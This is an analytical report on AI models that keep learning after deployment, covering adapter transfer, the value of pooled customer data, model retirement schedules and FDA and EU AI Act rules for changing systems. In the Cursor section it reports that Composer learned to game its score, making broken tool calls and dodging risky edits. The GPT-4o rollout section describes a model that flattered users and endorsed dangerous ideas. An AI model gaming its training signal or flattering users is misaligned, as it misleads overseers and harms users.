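Firm A's adapter fits only the model it was trained with. The numbers in BA are corrections to that model's weights, and a new model has different weights. If the new model's matrices have a different shape, the firm can't add BA to them at all. A full fork has the same problem on a larger scale, because the provider's improvements are in the new model and what the firm's copy learned is in the old one. If the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, with the same structure, the firm can try adding its changes to the new weights, but it would have to test whether they still work.

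Notes are easy to move to a new model because any model can read them. The work records and private tests in Nadella's scheme also carry over easily, since the firm can use them to train and check each new model. Speaking to Stratechery, he compared general models to successive releases of Windows, on which companies such as Adobe and Autodesk kept building. He said earlier attempts to adapt models "kind of didn't work" because firms lacked the tools and a system for collecting data.

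Retraining works only if the firm still has the records. Under zero data retention the provider keeps nothing, and if Firm A deletes its own copies after 30 days, eleven months of a year's corrections exist only in the old adapter. In *Trans-LoRA* (2024), Wang and colleagues replaced missing training data with invented examples. They had a language model write practice examples similar to the original task, used the old adapted model to answer them, and trained a new adapter on the answers. The new adapters mostly did as well as the old ones or better, even when transferred between the Llama and Gemma model families. But the tests used standard benchmark tasks, and a year of one firm's exceptions would be harder to reconstruct from invented examples.

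Even with good records, private learning gives a firm a reason to put off upgrades. Suppose Firm A's adapted model handles 92% of invoices without correction. The provider releases a better model that handles 88% without an adapter and would handle 95% with a retrained one. Switching on the first day would mean correcting more invoices, so Firm A waits until it has retrained and tested the adapter, whereas a firm that had taught its model nothing would switch at once. If retraining and testing take six weeks and new versions arrive every six to nine weeks, Firm A spends at least two thirds of its time on an old version.

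The provider could shorten the wait by retraining every customer's adapter before release, but only if it could use the customers' records. If each firm encrypts its records with its own keys, each must run or authorize the retraining. The provider also has to transfer pooled lessons to the new model, but it can do this once for all customers. If a learning upgrade arrived as a new base model, the firms that had invested most in private adapters might be among the last to adopt it, while firms that relied on notes could switch within days.

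## Whether the returns to pooled data overcome customers' objections

A provider would pay firms for permission to pool their lessons only if the lessons earned it more than it paid. The usual reason to expect this is the data flywheel, in which more use yields more data, which improves the product, which attracts more use. Patel's argument for one model that learns every job depends on this flywheel.

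### Learning within one customer and across customers

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes two ways a product can learn from its users. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's journey improves the traffic predictions everyone sees. A Nest thermostat learns within one user, because one family's preferred temperature doesn't help set the neighbors' thermostat. Pooling customers' data lets an AI learn across users, while a private adapter or notes file lets it learn within one.

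In their model, an incumbent and an entrant with equal costs compete on price over endless periods. Customers all value the products alike, so one firm wins everybody in each period. A product is worth

s + f(N)

where s is its value without any learning and f(N) is what learning adds, which grows with past sales N up to a maximum. For learning across users, N counts everyone the firm has served. For learning within one user, it counts how often that customer has bought before.

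A head start in data is worth less than the initial gap between products suggests. Suppose full learning adds 10 to a product's value in every period. The incumbent already has it, while the entrant's learning would add 0 in its first period, 5 in its second and 10 from then on. The entrant starts 10 behind, but it can attract customers with low prices and earn the money back later. If income loses a tenth of its value with each period of delay, the entrant's learning is worth a weighted average of 8.55 per period, so its basic product has to be only 1.45 better than the incumbent's. If income loses half its value with each period, the basic product has to be 6.25 better. A patient entrant whose learning eventually adds more than the incumbent's can win even with an equally good basic product.

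The same condition determines which provider wins under both kinds of learning, but the winner earns more from learning across users than from learning within each user. When a provider learns within each user, customers lose more by leaving as time goes on. They foresee this and demand a lower price at the start, much as Patel expects firms to be wary of lock-in. A provider choosing between equally effective kinds of learning would therefore prefer to pool data across users.

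A leading vendor is best protected when its agent learns both from each customer's own use and from other customers' use. A customer is then attached to the agent it has trained, and also wants to use the same vendor as other firms because what the agent learns from them will improve it next year. If everyone expects the leading vendor to stay ahead, it can keep its customers even when an entrant's product is better.

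The model leaves out customers' objections. Its customers cannot buy the product while refusing to contribute data, and they lose nothing when a rival receives the lessons learned from their data. Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, also warns that competition in markets built on language models works differently from competition on the older platforms that regulators had in mind when they restricted combining data.

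### How fast the returns fall

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel himself expected diminishing returns from deploying more copies. He thought the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He said he wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of copies.

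Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by the same percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate is proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the amount of data. Halving the data then multiplies the error rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. The table applies this to an agent that would mishandle 5% of invoices if every customer shared its sessions, and includes a steeper curve for comparison.

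| Share of customers that consent | Error rate, exponent 0.1 | Error rate, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Half | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| One in ten | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| One in a hundred | 7.9% | 19.9% |

Diminishing returns, often taken as a reason to doubt the flywheel, also make customers' refusals less effective. If nine firms in ten refused, the agent on the flatter curve would still get almost 94% of invoices right. Refusals hurt a provider more if the curve is steep, or if the firms that refuse do work that the others don't.

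A flat curve also makes it hard for one provider to pull far ahead, since having twice as much data as a rival would mean only about 7% fewer errors. This fits Patel's observation that earlier supposed flywheels, such as chat users' engagement and synthetic data, did very little to reduce competition. The three leading companies kept changing places every month or so, and he suspected that advances spread through poached staff, rumors or reverse engineering. By August 2026 Patel was instead stressing that the returns to being ahead would accelerate once deployment became part of training. He gave no new measurements to explain the change.

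### Why rare cases keep mattering

An average error rate can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most. Suppose a type of customs dispute arises on average once in a million sessions. A provider that collects a million sessions has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance falls to 39% with half a million sessions and below 10% with 100,000. Halving the data from a million sessions might raise the average error by only 7% but cut the chance of seeing the dispute by more than a third.

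How much this matters depends on the job. Hagiu and Wright point out in *Is knowledge power?* that a car has to handle odd cases that a film recommender can ignore. Driver-assistance systems such as Mobileye's might reach 90% accuracy after moderate use and need far more use to reach 99.99%, yet most of the economic value could come from that last improvement. Similarly, Firm A has to check an agent's work if it mishandles one invoice in twenty, but might stop checking if it mishandles one in ten thousand.

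This is a good reply to Patel's doubt about the millionth consultant, but it doesn't mean a provider should just collect more sessions. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting errors from 10% to 0.01% would take 10³⁰ times as much data. For hard jobs, a provider would need a better learning method or sessions from the particular firms that handle the rare cases.

### Evidence from search engines

Search engines have learned from their users for decades, so they offer the best measurements of how the returns to more data fall. *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, covers hundreds of billions of searches on two engines. Popular searches had much higher click-through rates (the share of searches in which the user clicks a result), but they may simply be easier to answer. The researchers therefore followed roughly 18,000 fairly new searches as each accumulated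 clicks.

Over the first 1,000 clicks, the click-through rate rose by about 2 percentage points, from starting levels of 67% and 71% on the two engines. Learning then appeared to slow. About 98% of clicks went to pages the engine already knew about, so the gain came from ranking those pages better, not from finding new ones. A gain of this size may still be a sizable share of the leaders' advantage. In the paper's example, if a newcomer could reach 60% without any user data and the leaders stood at 70%, 2 or 3 points would be 20–30% of the difference.

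He and colleagues also found that rare searches are less unusual than they look. When they grouped 1.1 billion rare searches by what the user apparently wanted, they found about a tenth as many distinct aims as searches. More data helped link rare searches to common ones. Firm B's strange freight invoice might likewise be an ordinary dispute in an unfamiliar layout, and a provider with more customers would be more likely to recognize it.

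*How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of data. The researchers kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data on past searches, across 12 levels. For some kinds of search, the small engine's results were about as good as Google's. Its results were worse overall because of rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic in the data, and more data about those searches improved the results.

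But better results do not necessarily win many customers. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's search logs to estimate what would happen if Google shared its data on searches and clicks with Bing, and concluded that this might have only a limited effect on market shares. In the paper's model, correcting users' beliefs and removing obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points. The January 2026 version reports that many Google users who were paid to try Bing preferred to keep using Bing. Habit seems to protect Google's market share at least as much as its data does.

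In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) used Yahoo data and found that more data on each user made learning across users more efficient. An AI provider might therefore learn more from a year of Firm A's sessions than from the same number of sessions scattered across many firms.

Search is an imperfect guide to how much agents would gain from pooled data. A click is quick, easily collected feedback on one list of links, while an agent's lesson about rebates may take months to confirm and could apply to thousands of different tasks. The search studies support the view that more data helps little with common cases and more with rare ones, but they don't show how quickly agents would improve at office work with more data.

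### What Cursor has gained from live use

Cursor has published the best-documented case of an AI product learning from live use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified scoring rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

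0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless p is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect reactions for the next round of training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of programming, and dismissed far fewer. This is a real improvement, but the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

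Composer, Cursor's agent, does longer jobs, and live training improved it by the 2–3% described earlier while cutting its response time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users in the comparison or show how the gains grew with the amount of data. They say that the feedback is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. A provider with few willing customers might therefore see almost no improvement at first, which the smooth curves in the table don't account for. Feedback is also most useful for the version of the model that produced it, so last year's sessions would be much less useful than this week's.

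More data can't correct a badly designed score. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the scoring. Without those changes, sessions from more customers would only have reinforced the habits.

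Cursor's market position fits Patel's view that data flywheels don't end competition. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price. But Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, so it is hard to tell how much of Composer's success comes from users' data.

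### What a provider can use instead

The more ways a provider has to get the same lessons, the less it would pay its customers. The most direct alternative is to hire people who know the job. Patel's December essay quotes Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that AI companies spend on doctors, PhDs and other experts, who write questions and work through the answers. A retired wholesale accountant could explain supplier rebates in a week for $4,000, at $100 an hour, without including Firm A's 4% in any of the examples.

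Companies also sell simulated workplaces where an AI can practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. But Jackson and colleagues find the computer much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they still want live sessions.

With synthetic and public data, providers can have little need for customers' data on a standard task. Users once had to train speech-recognition programs such as Dragon on their own voices. Over about a decade, researchers used existing databases to build systems that needed little or no training for each new user, and many companies could then sell transcription. Synthetic invoices could similarly replace most customer data for ordinary bookkeeping.

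A provider can also train on its own employees' interactions, as GitHub did with Microsoft employees when it first tested training on interaction data. This data covers programming very well but hardly covers tasks such as processing freight invoices.

Large archives of old records are a weaker substitute than they seem. Hagiu and Wright cite x.ai, a start-up whose software agent arranged meetings by email. Its founder said that Google, despite its vast numbers of emails and calendar entries, had no useful data for this purpose, because none of it showed how people respond when an agent negotiates with them. A provider's hired experts would lack this information too, since they can't know how Firm A's suppliers will react to a letter written by an agent.

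Some local knowledge is hard to replace but of little use to anyone else. Patel describes a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. The answer depends on how her laboratory prepares its slides, so a custom training program for that task wouldn't be worthwhile, and pooling her corrections would help few other laboratories. Customers' data is worth most to a provider when it contains lessons that many firms need and that nobody can write down or simulate, such as how to settle a disputed delivery without losing the buyer.

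### What consent would cost

Suppose 10,000 similar wholesalers use one provider's agent. Each gives it 20,000 invoices a year, and each mistake costs $20 to correct. The error rate follows the flatter curve and would be 5% if every firm shared its data. All the firms receive the merged model, and the provider can raise its prices by the full value of any improvement.

If 1,000 firms had agreed to pool their data, adding one more firm's sessions would save the group about $25,000 a year, but the last firm to join would save it only about $2,000. The provider should keep signing up firms until the next one would cost more than it saves.

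| Yearly payment each firm requires | Firms the provider would pay | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| $10,000 | About 2,300 | 5.8% |
| $50,000 | About 540 | 6.7% |

The two higher payments match the harm to Firm A in the earlier two-firm example, with and without a filter for its trade secrets. If Firm A pays $1,000 a month for its agent, free service would make up for the harm with the filter, but without the filter the provider would also have to pay Firm A cash. Patel's comparison with free search therefore holds only if the filter works.

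Even at $50,000 per firm, the provider in this example would profit from buying data from about one firm in twenty, and all 10,000 firms would benefit. With the steeper curve, the provider would pay that much to almost 2,000 firms. But the example overstates the returns to pooling, because real customers would keep part of the savings and rivals could imitate improvements they can see. If the model learned as much from the retired accountant's $4,000 of examples as from one firm's sessions, the provider wouldn't pay any firm $10,000 for its sessions.

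The firms most likely to sell their data are those whose competitive advantage lies outside the work the agent does. A wholesaler that competes on location and stock loses little if others learn how it books rebates, and a start-up short of cash may place a high value on free service. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* finds that a specialist firm can have reasons to share data with a larger generalist that enters its market, even for free. A trading firm or patent practice that sells its know-how would ask for much more in return, and a hospital or bank may be unable to sell its data at all.

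The firms willing to share their data for a small discount tend to have ordinary lessons that the provider could get elsewhere. The unusual disputes and negotiations occur mostly at firms with more to lose from sharing. The provider would do better to negotiate with those firms individually than to offer every customer the same discount, though that would be slow.

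## How quickly a new model version replaces the old one

A provider can finish a better model long before most of its customers use it, whether the improvement comes from pooling customers' lessons or from ordinary training. Part of the delay depends on the name an application uses to request the model. A dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one snapshot. A moving name, such as gemini-flash-latest, refers to whichever version the provider currently chooses, so the application gets a new model without a code change.

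Aliases that point to the latest model can also lag behind a release. Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, but didn't switch gemini-pro-latest to it until January 21, 2026, 64 days later. When Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, it switched gemini-flash-latest to the new model the same day.

### Why firms stay on an old version

Firms tailor their prompts to the behavior of one model. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that one question may pass through five prompts, from a safety check to the formatting of the answer, and that each needs retesting when the model changes.

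Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what happens when a customer changes only the model's name. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but the new model did reliably worse on 6% of the problems. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 4.1 points on mathematics and by 3.9 on following instructions. The drop in following instructions was almost entirely due to format, since it shrank to 0.04 points under a looser scoring rule that ignores surface details. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but it would affect a program that expects an exact format.

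In each comparison, results changed on between 12% and 24% of the questions. This range probably overstates the risk for routine invoices, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were inconsistent, and results can't change on questions that every model always gets right.

Firms also rely on model behaviors that their prompts never specify. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance fell in 22.9% of cases. Large falls were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers easy to skim.

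Pinning a model version doesn't guarantee identical behavior either. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. The paper's suspected cause is a silent change in the infrastructure, though random variation between answers could also explain a single failure.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied 5,139 code changes in which open-source developers moved away from retiring models. 94% of the applications had the model's name written directly into the code. The typical change added 6 lines for an application that used only prompts and nearly 700 for one with a fine-tuned model. This fits the expectation that firms with their own adapters will upgrade late. However, line counts don't include testing, which may be most of the work at a bank.

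### When the old version disappears

Customers pinned to a model snapshot have to move when the provider retires it. The table compares the retirement rules of OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*), Google (*Gemini deprecations*), Microsoft's Foundry service and AWS (*Model lifecycle*). The AWS rules cover models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since September 7, 2026.

| Service | Promised life | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement | Terms as of |
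|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | None stated | 6 months; 3 for specialized and image models; can be 2 weeks for previews | Fail | November 2026 |
| Anthropic API | Usually a year for current models | 60 days | Fail | December 2026 |
| Gemini API | Earliest date given for some models | "Advance notice" of no fixed length | Fail, or go to a newer model | June to November 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | 18 months; 12 for some models | 60 days | Go to a replacement on standard deployments, unless the customer opted out | May 2026 |
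| Amazon Bedrock | Earliest date given for some models | 6 months or 45 days | Fail | Since September 2026 |

Providers sometimes give less notice than usual. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and two GPT-4o snapshots on January 14, 2027. Three months' notice is half of OpenAI's minimum for generally available models, although OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.

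What matters for replacement is how long the old model survives after its successor appears. The next table calculates this from the providers' dates.

| Model | Released | Retired or replaced | Days in service | Days alongside a successor | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 491 | 393 (GPT-5.1) | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 427 | 286 (Sonnet 4.6) | 61 |
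| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 532 | 196 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 142 | 79 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 56 | 36 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 |

The last two rows show that requesting a model by name does not guarantee getting that model. On October 8, Google deprecated both models and began sending their requests to newer ones, with no earlier warning in its release notes. Developers who requested Gemini 3.7 Flash got Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. Google had also said on September 18 that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". Six weeks later, it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and scheduled the same rerouting for December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

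Rerouting requests from a retired model to another one keeps an application running, but on a model its owner may never have tested. An error is more disruptive, but it alerts the owner to the change. On Google's business cloud, requests to a retired model typically return an error, according to Google Cloud.

Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments move whenever it sets a new default version, or wait and move automatically when their current version retires. It gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default. Customers can also refuse automatic upgrades, but then their application stops working on the retirement date. Those who rent reserved capacity have to make the switch themselves.

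A firm that pins an old model version avoids many small changes, but may get several upgrades at once when that version is retired. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of two 2024 versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, skipping GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. If GPT-5.1 had been the first model able to learn on the job, the most cautious customers in eight Azure regions would have received it on the same schedule, without choosing it.

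Some firms can pay to keep using an old model longer. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and older models on Bedrock can enter a period of extended access. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens during extended access, twice its original price. Microsoft grants no extensions. A Bedrock customer may lose access to a retiring model early by leaving it unused for 15 days, which could happen to a firm that runs its agent only at the end of each month.

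### How much traffic moves in three months

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40% of a provider's traffic follows the latest version at once. The other 60% comes from pinned customers, who move evenly until the old version retires 365 days after the new one appears. On day t, the new version's share is

40% + 60% × t/365

On day 90, the new version's share is 54.8%, slightly more than the half that counts as fleet-wide here. If the old version retires after 180 days, the share on day 90 is 70%.

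| Old version retires | When pinned customers move | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 365 | Evenly | 45% | 55% | 70% |
| Day 180 | Evenly | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Day 365 | In the last 60 days | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Day 180 | In the last 60 days | 40% | 40% | 100% |

The new version's share of traffic on day 90 depends more on when customers are assumed to move than on the retirement date. If they ignore the new version until a 60-day notice arrives, as some of Anthropic's customers may, its share stays at 40% under either retirement date. If they move evenly over a year, the new version has more than half of traffic by day 90, as long as at least 34% of traffic switches to it automatically.

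For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the old and new versions ran side by side for 393 and 286 days respectively, so 365 days is a reasonable guess for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is much too long for Google's recent Flash models. If the overlap lasted 79 days, as it did for Gemini 3.5 Flash, all traffic would be on a newer model by day 90, even if customers who had pinned the old version wanted to keep it.

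Few measurements exist of how traffic splits between model versions, and most come from gateways, which are services that pass developers' requests to many providers' models. In late October 2025, about a month after its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for 17% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, for 12.3%, according to AIGazine. The new version therefore had 58% of the two models' combined traffic, compared with 45% on day 30 in the example. Claude Haiku 4.5 led the gateway with 24% of all tokens about two weeks after its release. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that the open model GLM 5.2 also joined the leaders within two weeks.

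Gateway customers probably switch models faster than most customers. The investor Tunguz (2025) found in data from another gateway, OpenRouter, that most models lose 60–70% of their users within a month, which suggests that many users are experimenting. By contrast, only 8% of the forced migrations in Kim's study went to another provider.

Price can keep a new model from replacing the old one. In spending data from the finance company Ramp, Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic's tokens a month after launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of OpenAI's mainline models, accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's, according to Tunguz. Anthropic's data retention rule also kept some firms away from Fable. A learning upgrade could make up more than half of a provider's use within three months if it replaced a popular model at the same price, as Sonnet 4.5 did, but almost certainly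 not if it were sold as an expensive extra tier.

### Fast and gradual releases

Ordinary ChatGPT users can't pin a model snapshot, so an update can reach them within a day or two. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users and endorsed doubtful and sometimes dangerous ideas. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

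OpenAI wrote on May 2 that its automated evaluations of the update had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It also thought that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

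Staged rollouts may miss problems in models that learn from their users. If people reward flattery, a model that trains on their reactions every day can learn to flatter, and a trial with a few users may approve it because they like flattery too. Average results can also hide problems. According to Xu and Wu, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that his team had looked at average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and missed cases in which usage was much higher.

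Popularity can also make a model harder to retire. One critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more gradually, after classifying it as the first of its models to reach a critical level of cyber risk. A limited set of organizations got access on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for approved defenders through its Daybreak program.

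Most customers were therefore due to get Astra within days, but the limits on its most dangerous abilities would last longer. A provider could release a learning upgrade the same way, giving everyone the new model within a week but letting only vetted customers switch on learning.

Even a short delay can keep a new version from carrying most of the traffic by a given date. If the provider in the traffic example spent 30 days on a limited release, and the year for pinned customers started after that, the new version would carry 49.9% of traffic on day 90 instead of 54.8%.

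### Pinning a model that changes every day

Customers can pin a model that learns daily only if the provider freezes copies of it. Saving a copy is cheap, but serving one is expensive, as it is for a private fork. If OpenAI applied its six-month notice period to a model that it updated every day, it would have to run more than 180 versions at once. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, at one byte per weight, those versions would take up about 120 terabytes of memory. Many of them would have hardly any users.

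A provider would more plausibly freeze a snapshot every few months and sell it alongside the version that keeps learning. OpenAI already sells something similar, though without the daily learning. It regularly updates the model behind chat-latest, and in November 2026 it recommended the GPT-6.2 family instead for production applications.

Suppose the provider freezes one snapshot each quarter, and Firm A tests each snapshot for six weeks before switching to it. The firm's model would then be between six weeks and about four and a half months behind the version that is still learning, and the firm's own corrections would not change the frozen weights.

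Firm A could keep learning from those corrections by adding a separate layer, either a notes file or an adapter, on top of the fixed base. It could save dated copies of the layer and restore the one from May if the agent picked up a bad habit in June.

Pinning the base alone would not assure Firm A that the tests it ran in January still applied in June, which was its reason for pinning. An agent that has absorbed 2,000 corrections since January may fail those tests even though the base is identical. The firm would have to repeat the tests regularly, or hold back new lessons until the agent had passed.

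Pinning is also a weaker barrier to a fleet-wide upgrade if the ability to learn comes from a feature around the model, like Anthropic's memory tool, because a provider can offer that feature with old snapshots as well as new ones. Pinned customers could then add learning without changing models, though they would probably have to switch the feature on and might have to alter their code.

If the provider runs the whole agent, customers may have even less time to adapt than they do with models. On September 17, 2026, Google replaced the May version of its Antigravity agent and scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days later, on October 5. Customers who ran the agent's tools on their own machines had to rewrite their code because Google had changed the tools' names and inputs. The agent was a preview, and short notice is normal for previews, but the first learning agent might well be a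 preview too.

Notes can move to a new base model, but an adapter needs retraining, and providers differ in how long they keep tuned models running. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base, and from January 6, 2027 it will no longer let even active customers start new training jobs on its self-serve platform. According to Microsoft's schedule, the ordinary version of GPT-4.1 was due to retire from Foundry on October 14, 2026, but customers can keep running their tuned versions until October 14, 2027. The firms that have trained a model the most may therefore stay on an old base a year longer than other customers.

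## How regulators treat systems that change after approval

A firm that pins a model version can move to a newer one whenever it likes, but a hospital has less freedom to update diagnostic software because a regulator has authorized a particular version for sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A maker that wants to make significant changes generally has to apply again.

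Suppose a program that looks for lung tumors in scans learns from radiologists' corrections. The FDA authorized a version in March that found 90% of tumors in tests. By June the program has learned from 5,000 corrections, and nobody has tested the version now in use. It may find 93% of tumors, or it may have become better at finding common tumors and worse at finding rare ones. If the FDA required a new application for every change, it would in practice forbid daily learning. It has instead begun to approve some changes in advance.

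### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The FDA proposed the idea in April 2019, Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024. Under a predetermined change control plan, a maker describes future changes in its application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

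1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance the maker expects from them.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The current guidance, FDA's August 2025 version, keeps these parts.

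A plan for the tumor program might allow retraining every quarter on scans from new hospitals, as long as each version found at least 90% of tumors in scans not used to train it. The maker couldn't use that plan to add fracture detection. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each marked as manual or automatic. The agency also asks whether an update will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals, so a plan could in principle cover either pooled or local learning.

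According to StarFish Medical, the 2024 guidance covered automatic updates, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning", and the 2025 version still does. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". If a maker departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale. An agent that learns whatever its users teach it would fit badly into this system, because its maker couldn't list in advance what it would learn.

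*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update, made under an authorized plan, to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on patients whose data had not been used to retrain it. It also had to do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

The fixed targets guard against a slow decline. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the last, a device could go from finding 90% of cases to 78% over twelve monthly updates without failing a test.

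Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Both experienced and inexperienced companies had obtained plans, so the researchers concluded that some barrier they hadn't identified was discouraging makers.

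The other makers have to apply again before making a significant change. Most would use the 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026 and found that 96.2% had used this procedure. The FDA aims to decide these applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. One application could therefore take the full three months within which this report counts a jump as sudden.

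It is unclear whether any authorized device learns continuously in use. When the FDA released its December 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't adapt over time. The FDA may have authorized an exception since then, but a plan alone doesn't show that it has, because plans also cover retraining by hand. Fibresolve, for example, was a locked device before its update.

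### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also lets a provider plan changes in advance, and covers many more fields than medicine. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, grades students or decides who can borrow money. Before selling one, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against rules on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does this itself, without waiting for a regulator.

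These duties do not apply yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the revised dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. A learning upgrade released in early 2027 would come before the duties apply to either group.

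Once the duties apply, a "substantial modification" will require a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. But the provider may not have to redo every test. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points to EU product safety guidance, under which companies needn't repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which would both benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification.

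The Act has an exception for systems that keep learning after release. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that changes to the algorithm and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A provider therefore has a reason to describe the permitted changes as broadly as it can. The FDA can reject a vague plan before the device goes on sale, but a provider that assesses its own system might not learn that its plan was too vague until a regulator investigated.

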